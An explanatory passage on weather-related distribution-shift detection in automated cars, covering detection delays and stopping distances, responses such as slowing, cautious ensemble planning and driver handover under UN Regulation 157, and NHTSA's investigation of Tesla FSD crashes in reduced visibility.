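A typical delay for the VAE detector in the braking test was 18 frames. At 20 frames a second this is 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 27 metres per second (97 km/h) travels about 24 metres. The car then still has to respond. If it stops, the total distance from the start of the shift is

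distance = speed × (detection delay + reaction time) + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The table uses assumed decelerations of 7 m/s² for hard braking on a dry road and 4 m/s² for moderate braking.

| Response | Detection | Waiting for the driver | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes hard | 24 m | 0 m | 52 m | 76 m |
| Car brakes moderately | 24 m | 0 m | 91 m | 115 m |
| Driver reacts after 3 seconds and brakes hard | 24 m | 81 m | 52 m | 157 m |
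| Driver doesn't react, and the car brakes moderately after 10 seconds | 24 m | 270 m | 91 m | 385 m |

A faster detector shortens the stopping distance much less than leaving out the wait for the driver. Deep SVDD's shortest average delay was 12 frames, which saves 8 metres, while leaving out a three-second wait for the driver saves 81 metres. On ice, where a car may slow by only about 1 metre per second each second, braking alone takes about 365 metres, so the detection delay adds comparatively little.

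These distances are measured from the edge of the fog. The first three responses all avoid a lorry stopped 200 metres into the fog, even if the camera never detects it, but none of them avoids one stopped 50 metres in. A weather alarm is therefore most useful when the hazard is still some distance ahead.

A collision monitor with a short horizon can warn too late. At ten steps a second, a five-step horizon covers half a second, or 13.5 metres at this speed. Hard braking would reduce the speed by only 3.5 metres per second before impact. Predicting further ahead would give more time, but the predictions would be less accurate, so the error allowance would have to grow.

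### Slow down, plan cautiously, hand over or stop

A false alarm does the least harm when the response is to slow down, because the car can speed up again. Slowing from 27 to 15 metres per second cuts the hard braking distance from 52 metres to 16. The car can also slow down without knowing exactly what is wrong. Slowing down does little for a car that is already skidding, where stability control has to act within a fraction of a second.

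False alarms can still create a risk, since a car that brakes on a clear motorway may surprise the driver behind. But there is some evidence that this danger is limited. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas for four years and closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The decision doesn't show how safe frequent slowing would be in fog, where following drivers see less.

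The car can also keep driving but choose its path more carefully. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to imitate expert drivers. Each network scores every possible path, and the most cautious version of their planner ranks each path by the lowest score any network gives it.

Suppose three networks give a swerve scores of −1, −1 and −6, and braking scores of −3, −3 and −4. Swerving has the better average, but braking has the better worst score, so the cautious planner brakes. The planner needs no separate alarm threshold, because the networks' disagreement affects the choice of path. Like any ensemble method, this offers little protection when all the networks make the same mistake.

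Handing over to the driver works only if the driver is ready. UN Regulation No. 157 (2021), on automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the system to request a takeover when it reaches its limits. If the system can predict the end of its operational design domain, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough that the car could still stop before that point. For events it can't predict, it must make the request as soon as it detects them.

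If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It slows down in its lane, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. The last row of the table shows this case. At 27 metres per second, a car that kept its speed during the ten-second wait would travel 361 metres between the request and stopping, which is far too long if visibility is 100 metres.

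The regulation partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to have strategies, such as reducing speed, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. In fog, it would be sensible for the car to slow down immediately while requesting a takeover, so that it travels more slowly during the ten seconds.

A car can stop at the roadside without a driver's help, but it has to find a free and safe place using the same sensors that triggered the alarm. Stopping in the lane is easier, but in thick fog other drivers may not see the stopped car in time. Both responses suit a lasting loss of vision better than a single high score.

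### Glare, fog and dust on American roads

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns late or missing warnings. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to recognise when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

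NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A Tesla killed a pedestrian in one crash, and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

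Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

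According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" at the camera eliminates the effect of glare. Even if it does, it may help much less with fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

Radar is much less sensitive to these conditions. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that cameras had become so good that radar made the overall signal worse. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for all related material.

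That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2. In several others, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise the problem after an obscured area comes into view, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or slows down when the system disengages or before.

NHTSA also asks Tesla for its alarm thresholds and its counts of correct, false and missed detections. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. A manufacturer that raises its alarm threshold after complaints about false braking may lose some of the warnings that drivers need in fog.

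An alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. A driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent alert, however early it appears.

The letter also lists public statements that could lead drivers to expect too much. In reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether such statements are accurate. According to the agency, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that it was up to them to intervene.

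Tesla has not published how its detector works. NHTSA asks how many of the training examples show fog, glare or dust, which suggests the detector is a classifier trained on labelled images. Most published detectors, by contrast, learn only from ordinary driving. The nine crashes show the harm that missed or late detection can cause, but they are not evidence that any published method fails.

These cases also can't be used to work out how often Tesla's detector fails. NHTSA selected them because they ended in a crash, so they don't include drives on which the detector gave a timely warning. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly. To calculate a rate, investigators would need the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly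 mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather.

Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026, although the company could ask for an extension and for confidential treatment of its answers. Tesla says publicly that drivers have to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to Reuters reporting relayed in FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as ongoing after a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on October 13, 2026. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far links the crash to poor visibility.
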